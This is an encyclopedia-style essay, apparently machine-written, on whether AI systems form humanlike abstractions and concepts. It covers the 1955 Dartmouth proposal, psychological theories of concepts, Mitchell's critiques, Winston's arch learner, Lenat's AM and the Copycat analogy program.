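# Whether AI systems form humanlike abstractions and concepts, the aim set at Dartmouth in 1955

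## The aim set in 1955 and what counts as a concept

A concept is a mental representation that a thinker uses to group things, draw inferences about them and build further thoughts. A person who has the concept of a bird can recognise birds, expect an unfamiliar one to fly off when a cat comes near, and combine the concept with others, such as migration. Abstraction is the process of keeping what several cases share and dropping the rest, or the result of that process. Calling something red, for example, abstracts from its shape. Whether machines can form concepts and abstractions, and whether theirs resemble those of people, are among the oldest questions in artificial intelligence (AI) and appear in the document that gave the field its name.

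### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that about ten people could spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The four proposers were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They conjectured that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On that basis, they wanted to find out how to make machines "use language, form abstractions and concepts", solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully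 selected group might make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

Concepts come up three more times in their list of problems. Under the heading of language, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Forming a generalisation would then mean "admitting a new word and some rules" by which sentences containing the word imply other sentences and follow from them. Suppose a machine holds sentences about hawks, pike and wolves, and then acquires the word "predator". The word becomes useful once the machine can infer "pike are predators" from "pike eat other fish", and from that infer "small fish keep away from pike". McCarthy and colleagues gave no such example, and they conceded that nobody had worked one out or formulated the idea precisely.

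In the Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon also asked how hypothetical neurons could be "arranged so as to form concepts". They cited considerable earlier work on this question, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts among others, and called the results partial. Under "Abstractions", they wrote that several types of abstraction can be defined distinctly and others less distinctly. They thought it worthwhile to classify these types and to describe how a machine could form abstractions from sensory and other data, but the proposal contains no such classification.

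The proposers' individual research plans are more concrete. Minsky observed that a machine could easily learn by trial and error, but would make very slow progress in a complicated environment unless it could form abstractions from what it sensed. He also wanted it to form abstractions of its own actions and pair them with the sensory ones, so that it could predict what an action would change. Such a machine would build an abstract model of its surroundings and test solutions there before trying them in the world. Rochester reported that he had already simulated neuron nets, partly to make the machine "form and manipulate concepts, abstractions, generalizations, and names" along lines that the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed for the brain. The first experiments had led to a revision of the theory's details, and a second set was in progress. McCarthy thought that complicated behaviour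 required trial and error at a higher level of abstraction, and that people managed this through language.

The Dartmouth proposal does not define a concept, offer a test for one, or require that a machine's concepts resemble ours. A mailing list drawn up after the summer project, which survives with the proposal's typescript, gives a working definition of the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. A machine with powerful concepts unlike ours could arguably meet that definition, but it would fail the stricter standard of later critics, who require humanlike concepts.

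Psychologists of the time used the word "concept" narrowly. According to the entry on categorisation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experimenters from 1956 onwards, starting with Jerome Bruner and colleagues, made up categories such as "all red triangles" or "all figures with two borders" and measured how quickly people discovered the rule. Programs can discover such rules too, and Patrick Winston's arch-learning program, an early success of symbolic AI, is a good example. But few everyday concepts turned out to be defined by rules of this kind.

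### Representations, words and categories

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the representational view as the default in cognitive science. On this view, concepts are mental items, comparable to words in an internal language, that thinkers combine into beliefs and desires. Others hold that a concept is an ability. For them, having the concept CAT (capitals mark the concept, not the word or the animal) consists in being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett supported this view with a regress argument. If a word gets its meaning from a mental item, that item's meaning also needs explaining, and appealing to another item only postpones the explanation. Defenders of representations reply that abilities leave too much unexplained, especially how people can think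 an unlimited number of different thoughts. A third group holds that concepts are meanings, understood as abstract objects that thinkers grasp, which allows for concepts that no human will ever have.

Whether a concept is an ability or a representation affects how to test machines for concepts. If it is an ability, sufficiently thorough tests will show whether a system has it. If it is a representation, two systems could pass the same tests although only one has the concept, so someone also has to examine their internal workings. The representational view applies to machines easily enough if "internal" replaces "mental", but inferring a representation from behaviour is risky. Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess computer of which it makes sense to say that it thinks it should get its queen out early, although its programmers know that nothing in it represents that maxim.

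A concept differs from a category, which is a set of things in the world. In Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, the psychologist Gregory Murphy gives the example of trucks, where his concept of trucks may not match the actual category. Not every category is worth having a concept for. Murphy's desk held some dust, papers, a computer monitor, two pens, a cup and an orange, but one can infer almost nothing about a thing from knowing that it belongs to that set. Knowing that something is a truck lets one infer a great deal about it, even if one has never seen that truck before.

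Words and concepts do not match one to one. "School" can mean a building or an institution, and people seem to have concepts for which they have no word. Speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese name boxes, jars and cartons differently, but those differences do not predict how they sort the same containers by similarity. Using a word correctly is therefore evidence that a system has the matching concept, but it is not the same as having it.

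### Five theories of what a concept contains

The oldest theory, with roots in Plato and Aristotle, is that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The standard example is BACHELOR, which applies to something if and only if it is an unmarried man. The theory is economical because the same conditions explain how people learn a concept (by assembling them), how they apply it (by checking them) and what it refers to. But KNOWLEDGE is hard to define this way. Philosophers had long defined it as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and after dozens of papers they still have not agreed on a replacement.

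Definitions also fail to explain how people categorise things. People are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is, which should not happen if all fruits satisfied one definition equally. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), had thirty college students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed with one another about bookends, and often with their own earlier answers.

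Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s produced the main alternative, prototype theory. On this view, a concept is a summary of the features that members of a category tend to have, with more weight on the more common ones, and a thing falls under the concept if it matches the summary well enough. The concept BIRD fits this theory, since robins fly, sing and nest in trees, as many birds do, while penguins do none of these and swim with wings that look like fins. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed that an item is typical to the degree that it has features frequent in its own category and lacks features frequent in others. They tested this with invented categories, and people learned the items with common features sooner and rated them as more typical. The standard difficult case for the theory is PET FISH. People think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, but bright colour is not part of the prototype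 of a pet or of a fish. If concepts were only prototypes, it would be hard to explain how the combined concept is formed from its parts.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that there may be no summary at all. A person remembers individual examples, or exemplars, and judges a new thing by its similarity to them. SPOON fits this nicely: someone who remembers a metal teaspoon and a wooden cooking spoon can recognise more of either kind, whereas an average of the two would describe neither very well. Robert Nosofsky turned the idea into a general mathematical model. In the version that Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, applied to earlier experiments, each example is a point in a space whose dimensions are the properties people attend to. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

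similarity = exp(−c · distance)

Nosofsky and Johansen explain that c, the sensitivity, relates judged similarity to distance in the psychological space. The probability of putting a new item in category A is its summed similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by its summed similarity to the remembered members of all the categories being considered.

In this example, c = 1 and two categories, A and B, have two remembered members each. The new item is at distances 1 and 3 from the members of A, and at distance 2 from both members of B.

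Similarity to A: exp(−1) + exp(−3) ≈ 0.368 + 0.050 = 0.418

Similarity to B: exp(−2) + exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 + 0.135 ≈ 0.271

Probability of A: 0.418 / (0.418 + 0.271) ≈ 0.61

The average distance is 2 in both cases, but A is more likely to be chosen because one close match counts for more than two moderate ones. Raising c to 2 increases the probability of choosing A to about 0.79. When c is close to zero, everything is almost equally similar and the probability is about 0.5.

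A model that stores only examples can fit evidence that seems to favour prototypes. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1977) taught people to sort descriptions of strangers into two clubs by age, education and marital status. Afterwards people classified the clubs' prototypes most confidently, though they had never seen them, as though they had extracted a summary of each club. When Nosofsky applied an example-only model with a single adjustable number, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's classification ratings, and the unseen prototypes again ranked highest. A prototype is similar to many members of its own club and unlike those of the other, so adding up the similarities favours it without any stored summary. People who seem to abstract may therefore only be comparing new cases with remembered examples, and the same may be true of any machine judged only by its answers.

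In Murphy's assessment, exemplar models have outperformed prototype models in most direct comparisons, but the experiments usually show people the same few items repeatedly, which is not how people learn an everyday concept such as SQUIRREL. The concept UNICORN is also hard to explain as a set of remembered examples, because people learn it through words, without having encountered a unicorn.

Both theories treat the learner as rather passive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes concepts in prototype theory as adjusting to new stimuli and being activated by resemblance, with little room for reflection or active revision. In 1985, Murphy and Medin argued instead that a concept is part of a small explanatory theory of its subject, as did Susan Carey. In experiments that fit this view, Frank Keil told adults and children about a raccoon that someone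 had dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly stuff, and showed them a picture of a skunk as the outcome. From about the age of four, they agreed that it was still a raccoon, but they said that a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder. A rough theory of what makes an animal or a tool what it is can explain both answers, while resemblance cannot.

Explanations also speed up learning. Murphy describes two invented kinds of building. Donkers are under water, have thick windows and fish as pets, and are reached by submarine. Blegdavs are in the desert, have polar bears as pets, and are also reached by submarine. People learn coherent concepts like donkers much faster than incoherent ones like blegdavs. One problem for the theory view is that people with different theories seem to share concepts. A patient who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles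 is wrong about arthritis, which is possible only if the patient's concept refers to arthritis. If the surrounding theory fixed the concept, the patient and their doctor would be talking about different things.

Difficulties like these led Jerry Fodor to a radical view, conceptual atomism. It holds that the concept expressed by a single word generally has no internal structure and gets its content from its connection to things in the world, on the model of names. Saul Kripke asked his readers to imagine that a man called Schmitt had discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic and that Kurt Gödel had stolen the proof. "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, whatever false description people associated with him. Atomism has more trouble with concepts of Venus and with the concept DIVISION. Babylonian astronomers had two concepts of Venus without realising that they were thinking of one planet,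 and a link to the planet alone cannot distinguish the two. On Carey's evidence, a child who does not see that repeated division never reaches zero has not properly grasped DIVISION, so that inference seems to be part of the concept.

No single theory of concepts is generally accepted. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, proposed a compromise in which a concept is an atomic representation linked to several kinds of structure. The atom would fix what the concept refers to, a prototype would serve for quick sorting, and a theory would serve for considered judgment. Edouard Machery instead argued in 2009 that prototypes, examples and theories have so little in common that psychologists should stop speaking of concepts altogether. Most have not followed him. The pluralist view, that concepts involve several kinds of structure, is now common, but it makes it harder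 to decide whether a machine has a concept, because a system might have one of these structures and lack the others.

### Neural networks, language models and regularities

Most of the AI systems now under discussion are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, after multiplying each by the strength, or weight, of its connection. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. What the network has learned is spread across the weights, so it is hard to identify by inspecting them.

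A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next in a passage, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training in working through a problem at length before answering, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start over. Researchers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule.

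Training of this kind picks up statistical regularities, or patterns in what occurs with what, but a regularity is not yet a concept. The entry on categorisation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with birds. Eyes, feet and skin occur together in birds as reliably as wings, beaks and feathers do, but people treat only the wings, beaks and feathers as what makes something a bird. Co-occurrence alone does not explain this difference. Contrast with other animals explains part of it, and knowledge of what wings are for may explain the rest.

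A system can also rely on a regularity instead of a concept without anyone noticing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). An AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, even when the experimenters withheld the diagrams. It could do this because of some accidental association between the wording of the questions and the right answers. Mitchell compares the system with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever it could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer.

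Statistics and concepts overlap, though. Linguists have long worked with the idea that the words around a word reveal a good deal of its meaning. Language models learn from that evidence, and they reproduce several classic findings about people. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they generalise a new fact more readily from robins than from penguins. Prototype theory is itself a theory about how often features occur. The difference between a statistical regularity and a person's concept matters when the usual pattern breaks. The link between looking like a skunk and being one fails for Keil's raccoon, which has been made to look like a skunk, but a person can still recognise it as a raccoon.

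### Mitchell's verdicts of 2021 and 2023

In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) made the best-known case that AI had not achieved the Dartmouth group's aim. She quoted the group's sentence about abstractions and concepts and concluded that no existing system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. An analogy, in this sense, is the recognition that two situations share a pattern of relations although their parts differ. In her view, people extend every concept by analogy.

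Her example is BRIDGE. A vision system of the time could correctly label a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge with almost none of the understanding that people have of the concept. People also understand a bridge of ants, the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap. They can say what would happen if someone drove across a raised drawbridge, and they can use a leg to make a bridge from the couch to the coffee table.

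Some of the systems she reviewed had impressive scores, but her argument rests on her reasons for discounting them. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test, present a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. Andrew Lovett and colleagues built a program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in one version by aligning logical descriptions of the figures. But people had already provided most of the concepts, because they had divided each image into objects and the programmers had listed the attributes, relations and possible changes the program could look for. People had also provided most of the concepts for a system by Stefan Depeweg and colleagues that solves Bongard problems, in which the solver must find what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. Of the original hundred problems, the system's hand-written vocabulary could express 39, and it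 found rules for 35 of those.

Neural networks need no such vocabulary, but Mitchell objected that they required large sets of examples and much retraining for each new task, and were prone to learn statistical shortcuts in place of the concepts their designers intended. She argued that the essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot learning, which means learning a new category, word or rule from one or a handful of examples. Training a system on tens of thousands of problems of one type therefore defeats the purpose. She recommended tests that span several domains, need little or no training on the test material, and make the solver produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. She also wanted them to rest on core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, number, space and agents that infants are thought to start with.

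The second verdict came in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Bennie Mols interviewed Mitchell for Communications of the ACM and reported that AI had made astonishingly little progress in forming concepts and that the problem remained fundamentally unsolved. Mitchell's own remarks were more mixed. She had tried GPT-3 on letter-string puzzles and found that it had learned the idea of a successor to a surprising degree, though its grasp was "not perfect, not robust", and she disagreed with calling such models mere parrots. She was also "pretty convinced", wrongly as later models showed, that GPT-type models would not soon solve ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which each rule has to be found from a few examples. The best program at the time scored about 20% on it.

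Both verdicts predate reasoning models, so their central claim needs testing against newer systems. Mitchell's tone has since changed. In the Quanta Magazine interview of July 2026, she said she would never have dreamed that training on human text and images could lead this far, and she was willing to call it creative when a model solved an open problem by joining two parts of mathematics. She still regards AI as an alien kind of intelligence that works differently from ours. Her main point is now about measurement, and it rests on an old distinction in psychology between performance, the score a system gets, and competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A student can perform well without competence by memorising a worked solution, or perform badly despite competence because of fear.

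### Six criteria for a humanlike concept

There is no single test for a "humanlike concept", because the theories emphasise different things. Together with Mitchell's argument, they suggest six criteria: the system has learned the concept from few examples, can apply it to unfamiliar cases, can use it in several ways, organises it as people do, can combine it with other concepts, and can form a new concept when none of its existing ones fits. Researchers do not agree that any one of these is decisive, and there is a reasonable argument against each.

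Mitchell's standard is learning from few examples, and the explanatory-theory view holds that people meet it because they bring knowledge to the task, as they do with donkers. Researchers on Bayesian concept learning make a similar claim in mathematical terms, with prior expectations in place of the knowledge in Murphy's account. The standard is hard to apply because it is unclear how much earlier learning to count. An adult who learns a new concept from two examples has decades of experience, while a language model that does so has already been trained on far more text than she could read. It is not obvious which of them gained the greater advantage from earlier learning.

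Theories of prototypes and of stored examples both exist largely to explain how people handle new cases, and Mitchell's bridge examples include cases that look nothing like the old ones. An experimenter can give people an unfamiliar case by inventing a new category, but it is harder to say what is unfamiliar to a language model. Mitchell concedes that outsiders do not know what a model has trained on, and that she does not know how to talk about transfer to new material when a system has trained on nearly everything in a field.

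On the pluralist view, sorting, inferring and explaining draw on different structures attached to one representation, so a concept should serve several uses. Someone who can define a bridge but cannot recognise one, or cannot say what would happen if it were raised, has at best part of the concept. Mitchell reports a mismatch of this kind in language models, which write coherent short stories and then often fail, in odd ways, to answer questions about them. But pluralism also weakens the criterion, because if the structures really are separate in people, some unevenness is normal. The question is then how much unevenness a humanlike system may show.

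The criterion that an AI system's concepts be organised like people's comes from Rosch. The system should treat robins as more typical birds than penguins, and its borderline cases should be roughly the same as people's. This criterion is the closest to the word "humanlike", but it is also the easiest to do without, and the 1955 proposal does not require it. People rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and are much more likely to deny that it is a real triangle or that its angles add up to 180 degrees. A machine that copied these judgments would be worse at geometry.

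The ability to combine concepts matters most to Fodor and others who think of concepts as words in a language of thought. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, a strict version of this requirement, a thinker who can think that birds fly and that fish swim must also be able to think that fish fly, whether or not it is true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science includes free recombination in what many theorists mean by a concept. But any program that manipulates symbols can recombine them without limit, whether or not they mean anything to it, so the harder test is whether it can make sense of the result. People, for example, know that "chocolate" in "chocolate cake" names an ingredient, while "birthday" in "birthday cake" names the occasion.

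Copycat, an analogy program that Mitchell built with Douglas Hofstadter in the 1980s, could not make a new concept because it had no mechanism for adding lasting concepts to those they had given it. The best human example of meeting this criterion comes from the theory view. In Carey's account, children at first do not distinguish weight from density, and learn to do so only by reorganising their whole theory of matter. Philosophers have found this puzzling, since if learning only rearranges concepts one already has, it can never produce one that is really new. Few adults ever add a concept to science, but many put together a category such as "things to sell at a garage sale" on the day they move house. Psychologists count that as making a concept too, so the criterion can be very hard or fairly easy to meet.

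## Two early programs that formed concepts: Winston's arch learner and Lenat's AM

The Dartmouth proposers gave no example of a machine forming a generalisation. Patrick Winston supplied one in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1970. His program learned words such as "arch" from a teacher who showed it arrangements of toy blocks. Six years later, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University finished AM, a program that had no teacher and made mathematical concepts by varying the ones it already had. Both programs are symbolic, meaning they store what they learn as explicit descriptions with labelled parts. A person can read these descriptions, unlike the weights of a neural network.

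### Learning the arch from four scenes

*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971), written at the MIT laboratory where Winston built his program, describes step by step how it works. The program first turns a scene into a network, in which some points represent blocks and labelled arrows represent relations between them, such as contact and support. Winston built in the ability to recognise these relations. Because the network records only relative positions, two arches that look quite different can have the same description.

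The first scene shows two upright bricks with a third lying across them. The teacher calls this an arch, and the program stores the network under that name. The network does not yet distinguish the features every arch must have from those that are incidental to this example.

*Arch: two upright bricks support a third brick.*

In the second scene, the uprights stand against each other. The program compares the new network with those in its memory, which include tables and towers. The arch is the closest match, so the program tentatively labels the scene an arch. It also records the difference between the two networks, which is that the uprights now touch. When the teacher says that this is not an arch, the program marks contact between the uprights as forbidden.

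*Arch: two upright bricks support a third brick; the uprights must not touch.*

In the third scene, the uprights no longer support the other brick, and the teacher again says it is not an arch. This time the most prominent difference is a missing relation, so the program makes that relation a requirement.

*Arch: two upright bricks must support a third brick; the uprights must not touch.*

The fourth scene has a wedge on top in place of the brick, and the teacher says it is an arch. Winston had the program look in memory for the smallest existing class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", though it could have invented the class "brick or wedge" instead.

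*Arch: two upright bricks must support a prism; the uprights must not touch.*

Winston called a non-example that closely resembles an example a near miss. He later explained to MIT students in *Lecture 15* that a near miss is informative because it differs from the current description in only one kind of relation, so the program can identify which relation rules it out. In his scheme, near misses always narrow a concept and further examples always widen it. He contrasted this with neural networks, which learn little, if anything, from each of thousands of examples.

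The method depends heavily on the teacher. Minsky and Papert warned that showing the scenes in the wrong order could lead the program into errors it couldn't recover from. Ryszard Michalski of the University of Illinois later used similar steps without a teacher to arrange the examples. His program received all the positive and negative cases at once, started from a description of one positive case, and searched for changes that would make the description cover more positive cases and fewer negative ones. According to Winston, its descriptions of soybean diseases were better than those in the plant pathology books.

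### The vocabulary behind the arch

The finished description does not mention a hole. Minsky and Papert acknowledged this and imagined a child who learns about arches by playing with blocks and a toy car. Pushing the uprights together stops the car, so the child has a reason to care about the gap. Winston's program learns that the gap matters only from the teacher. On the view that concepts belong to small explanatory theories, the program has learned what arches look like but not why they have that form.

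It could not have learned about the hole from more scenes either, unless its vocabulary could express one. The University of Edinburgh's *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (1981) is the manual for a reconstruction of Winston's program. Before teaching the arch, the user must define five families of possible properties and relations: shape, touching, orientation, direction and support. The reconstruction starts with two descriptions of an arch, one as narrow as the first example and one that excludes nothing, and each informative scene moves them closer together. When they coincide, it announces that it has learned the concept. Learning therefore consists of choosing among possibilities that the user has already defined. The user also types in a description of every scene, whereas Winston's original program produced its own.

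The supplied classes also determine how far the program generalises. In another lesson that Minsky and Papert describe, it learned the concept of a column from six scenes. The first example had three blocks and the last had four. The smallest class in memory that contained both "three" and "four" was "integer", so the program generalised to columns with any number of blocks. If Winston had given it the concept of a small integer, it would have learned a narrower concept from the same six scenes.

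Minsky and Papert knew the complaint that a program of this kind has not learned anything by itself. They replied that learning comes in degrees of independence, from a child discovering things alone to one who hears a clear explanation from an expert. This is a reasonable defense of the program's reliance on a teacher, since people learn many concepts that way. It is less convincing as a defense of its reliance on a supplied vocabulary, because a pupil can often pick up a missing word or notice a property that nobody has pointed out.

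### How AM reached numbers and primes

Lenat wanted a program that would choose its own subjects. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that began with 115 elementary concepts, including sets, lists, equality and union. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, most of them empty, for details such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat included nothing about numbers or proof.

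About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, directed the work. A heuristic could fill a slot, create a concept or propose a task. One of them proposed generalising any concept for which the program had found very few examples. Another proposed looking at extreme cases. Every proposed task went on a list with the reasons for doing it, and each reason had a numerical rating. The program repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority, which it calculated, apart from scaling, as follows:

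priority = √(sum of the squared ratings) × (0.2 · worth of the action + 0.3 · worth of the slot + 0.5 · worth of the concept)

For reasons rated 100, 100 and 200, the square root of the sum of the squares is about 245. Two reasons rated 100 give about 141, so one strong reason counts for more than two half as strong. The exact formula did not matter much. When Lenat made AM alternate between the best task and one chosen at random, it took only about twice as long, although it no longer looked to an observer like a rational researcher.

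AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few, so it generalised the test for equality to a looser relation, "has the same length as". From this relation it developed the natural numbers at its 44th task. It derived addition from the union of sets. At task 57 it defined multiplication as replacing every member of one collection with a copy of another and merging the results. For example, replacing each of three items with a pair leaves six items. AM later arrived at multiplication in three other ways, including repeated addition, and this agreement raised the concept's score.

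A heuristic for taking the inverse of an interesting operation then led AM from multiplication to divisors. At task 66, AM examined numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 examples with two and 11 with three. To find a pattern among those with three, it picked 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49, and checked which other concepts included it. The number 49 was odd and a perfect square, but only "perfect square" also fitted the other ten. AM next took the square roots of these numbers and found that each root had exactly two divisors. It estimated the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the interest score of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told it to call them primes.

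AM then produced the conjecture that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It applied the same line of investigation to addition and produced Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM printed a warning that this conjecture would be "cute but useless", because primes had come from division and had no close connection with addition. Lenat cited the fact that both conjectures came from the same line of investigation as evidence that he had not written special rules to produce one famous result.

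AM grew to about 300 concepts before it ran out of time or memory. It never mastered remainders or the relation "greater than", and its choices became worse as it moved away from the concepts it started with. It discovered nothing on its own that mathematicians did not already know, unlike the AI systems that were producing new mathematics in 2026.

### The dispute over AM

Other researchers doubted that the published heuristics could explain these results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of poor reporting in AI research. They charged that Lenat's general account of a simple, uniform mechanism did not match the details of the program, and they called its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. A few hundred general rules that lead from sets to primes would be a notable finding about concept formation, but readers cannot tell whether AM demonstrated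 this if undocumented code did an important part of the work.

Lenat conceded some of this. His program combined several rules that his thesis listed separately, so it had about 150 rules, some of them very large. He maintained that the mechanism for choosing tasks worked as he had described.

Lenat's attempt to build a successor, Eurisko, led to a deeper explanation. In *EURISKO*, he blamed AM's eventual failure on its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and he meant Eurisko to learn heuristics as well as concepts. Learning heuristics proved much harder. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM had depended on a close relationship between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its definitions. Small changes to a short piece of Lisp code that defines a mathematical concept often produce another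 meaningful concept.

The step from equality to number shows why. In simplified form, a Lisp test for equal lists works like this:

*Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal.*

Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test that runs through both lists and checks only whether they end together:

*Two lists match if both are empty, or if the rest of each list matches.*

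This tests whether two lists have the same length, which is the beginning of the concept of number. Deleting the other condition instead leaves a test for whether two lists start with the same item, which is also a sensible concept. When Lenat made similarly short edits to heuristics, or rules of thumb, the results were almost always useless.

Lenat and Brown's explanation makes AM's success easier to understand but less general. Lenat had supplied 115 concepts and, without fully realising it, a notation, Lisp, in which a small change to one good mathematical idea often produces another. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat had, however, tested changes to the scores, concepts and heuristics.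 Those tests show that AM did not need finely adjusted numbers, but they do not measure how much its success depended on Lisp.

### The two programs and the six criteria

Winston's program clearly learns from few examples, if its built-in vocabulary counts as prior knowledge. The criterion hardly applies to AM, which generated dozens of its own examples and had no target concept to learn.

Both programs could handle new cases, within narrow limits. Winston's could recognise an arch made of unfamiliar blocks, but not the arch of a foot. Adding vocabulary would not necessarily solve this. Mitchell points out that anyone describing the Golden Gate Bridge in logical form must first decide whether "bridge" is an object, a property or a relation between two places. A description that suits the Golden Gate may not match a politician's claim to be a bridge to the next generation, although people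 see the connection. With her own program, Copycat, she tried to let descriptions change during the comparison. AM also worked in plane geometry, where it arrived at concepts such as parallel lines and similar triangles, but only after Lenat had added about two dozen geometric concepts by hand.

Both programs could use a concept in more than one way. Besides recognising arches, Winston's program could solve picture analogies by comparing the difference between one pair of scenes with the difference between another. Minsky and Papert thought it would be easy to turn its description of an arch into instructions for building one. AM could find examples of primes and form conjectures about them, but it could not prove its conjectures.

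The program's concept of an arch is organised partly like a person's. Its "must" and "must not" conditions work like a definition, while its other features are only typical, so the program would probably accept an arch with unusually shaped uprights. Minsky and Papert considered the program a reasonable model of how a child might learn, but they argued from imagined play and did not compare its judgments with children's. AM's primes have a strict definition, as they do for mathematicians, so they are little evidence of how everyday concepts are organised.

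The programs do better at combining concepts. Once Winston's program had learned "arch", it could describe a scene of nine blocks in terms of arches instead of listing the many relations between all nine. AM restricted addition to primes and looked for cases where p + q = r and all three are prime. Either p or q must be 2, so the other two primes differ by 2, which led AM to what mathematicians call prime pairs. The combination made sense, and AM could investigate it further.

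AM has the stronger claim to have made new concepts, since it reached numbers from starting concepts that included none. A follower of Fodor could object that AM only rearranged what it had, because Lisp could already express "same length", though the same objection would apply to a child who builds the concept of number from simpler ones. A more specific weakness is that AM could not make new heuristics to suit its new concepts. After it formed the concept of a prime, it still investigated primes with rules that Lenat had written before AM had any numbers.

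## Letter-string analogies, from Copycat to language models

Winston's program had one fixed way of describing a scene, so it could not have connected an arch of blocks with the arch of a foot. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised small puzzles in which a good answer depends on changing the description along the way. Two of them start from the same example:

*If abc becomes abd, what does iijjkk become?*

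*If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?*

An obvious description of the example is "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Applying this rule strictly to iijjkk gives iijjkl, which breaks up a pair. It seems more natural to treat each pair as a unit and answer iijjll. The solver then keeps the rule but replaces the concept "letter" with "group of letters".

The puzzle about xyz is harder because z has no next letter. One can use the rule "replace the last letter with d" and answer xyd, but wyz is more satisfying. The string abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet, while xyz stops at the end. If a corresponds to z, "last" becomes "first" and "next" becomes "previous", so the rule is now "replace the first letter with the previous one in the alphabet". Hofstadter called this kind of substitution slippage. He used letters because the puzzles require almost no knowledge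 of the world, though they still require a person to decide which concepts fit.

### How Copycat solves a puzzle

Copycat, Hofstadter and Mitchell's program, solves these puzzles with few components. Mitchell explains that its key idea is to treat analogy-making as a kind of perception, in which the program works out how to describe the strings while it compares them. Its permanent knowledge is a network of concepts such as "successor", "group", "first" and "last", with links between related ones. Its short-term memory is a workspace that at first contains only the puzzle's strings. Many small processes, called codelets, build and destroy structures there.

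In the puzzle about iijjkk, the codelets begin more or less at random. One detects that b is the successor of a, and another detects that the two i's are the same and groups them. Each discovery activates the matching concept in the network, and an active concept triggers more codelets that search for other instances of it. So once Copycat has grouped ii, it is more likely to find jj and kk. Competing structures also appear, such as a link between the neighbouring j and k. According to *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project* (2018), some codelets propose a structure and others then test how well it fits with everything else.

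As the groups become established, other codelets detect that ii, jj and kk form a sequence, as a, b and c do, and connect the matching parts of the two strings. They match c with kk because each comes last. But c is a letter and kk is a group, so the match requires "letter" to slip to "group". Copycat applies the same slippage to its rule, changing "replace the last letter with its successor" to "replace the last group with its successor", and answers iijjll.

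A number called the temperature controls how random the process is. It is high while the structures fit together badly, so the program explores, and it drops as they become coherent, so the program commits to them. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021) records a workshop where Mitchell explained that Copycat's temperature is a feedback mechanism, unlike the temperature in other algorithms. When Copycat finds no successor of z, the temperature rises again and the program can reconsider its structures. It sometimes reaches wyz this way, but it more often gives xyd.

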